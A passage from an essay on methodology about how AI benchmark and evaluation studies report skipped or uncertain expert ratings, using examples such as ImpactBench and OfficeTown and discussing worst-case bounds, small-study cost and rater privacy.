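The assumptions in the last row should differ enough to test the claim. If one assumes that skippers resemble the raters and another that they resemble raters in the same field, the two answers may be similar and both wrong. At least one assumption should allow skippers to disagree with the raters, and worst-case bounds are the simplest way to do this.

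ImpactBench provides enough detail for readers to calculate how uncertain answers affect support for its examples. Reviewers made 33 assessments of whether example conversations properly tested a measure, answering yes in 20, no in three and uncertain in ten. Support is 61% if uncertain answers count as withholding approval and 87% if they are excluded. It would be 91% if every uncertain answer had become a yes. Reporting only the 87% would have concealed nearly a third of the assessments.

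*OfficeTown* (2026), which includes a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, also discloses gaps in its human review. Of its 406 tasks, 394 have feedback from human experts and 12 have only a review by a model. Anyone who distrusts the model's review can leave out those 12 and see whether the results change. The paper also acknowledges that humans did not review later changes to the tasks.

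In 98.9% of 1,011 recorded assessments, reviewers called themselves familiar or very familiar with the task. That is reassuring about the people who reviewed, but the figure would be just as high if others had turned tasks down because they didn't know the field.

### Is this too much for a small study?

A researcher with five volunteers and no budget can meet this standard. Everything in the second column of the table comes from counting cells in a grid of 30, which takes perhaps half an hour. The standard doesn't require checking labels with outside specialists or following up with raters who skipped items, both of which cost money.

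Each skip can matter more in a smaller panel. Three skips decided the verdict on N1, but that many among 500 raters would rarely change a verdict.

Privacy is a better objection to publishing each expert's skip rate. If a paper names its five physicians and lists their skip rates, colleagues can see who admitted to not knowing something, and those physicians may guess next time instead of skipping. A small study can report the range across experts without names, or share the full grid only with researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

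A study that honestly reports "one or two of three answers pass" may also look weaker than one that reports "33% pass" from the same ratings. Editors and funders can reduce the pressure to report a single percentage by asking every study for the same six items. Until they do, a small team can protect itself by making a narrower claim, such as "Two neurologists judged this answer inadequate, and the other three physicians declined to judge it." This claim needs no assumption about the missing ratings and is probably more useful to a hospital than a percentage.
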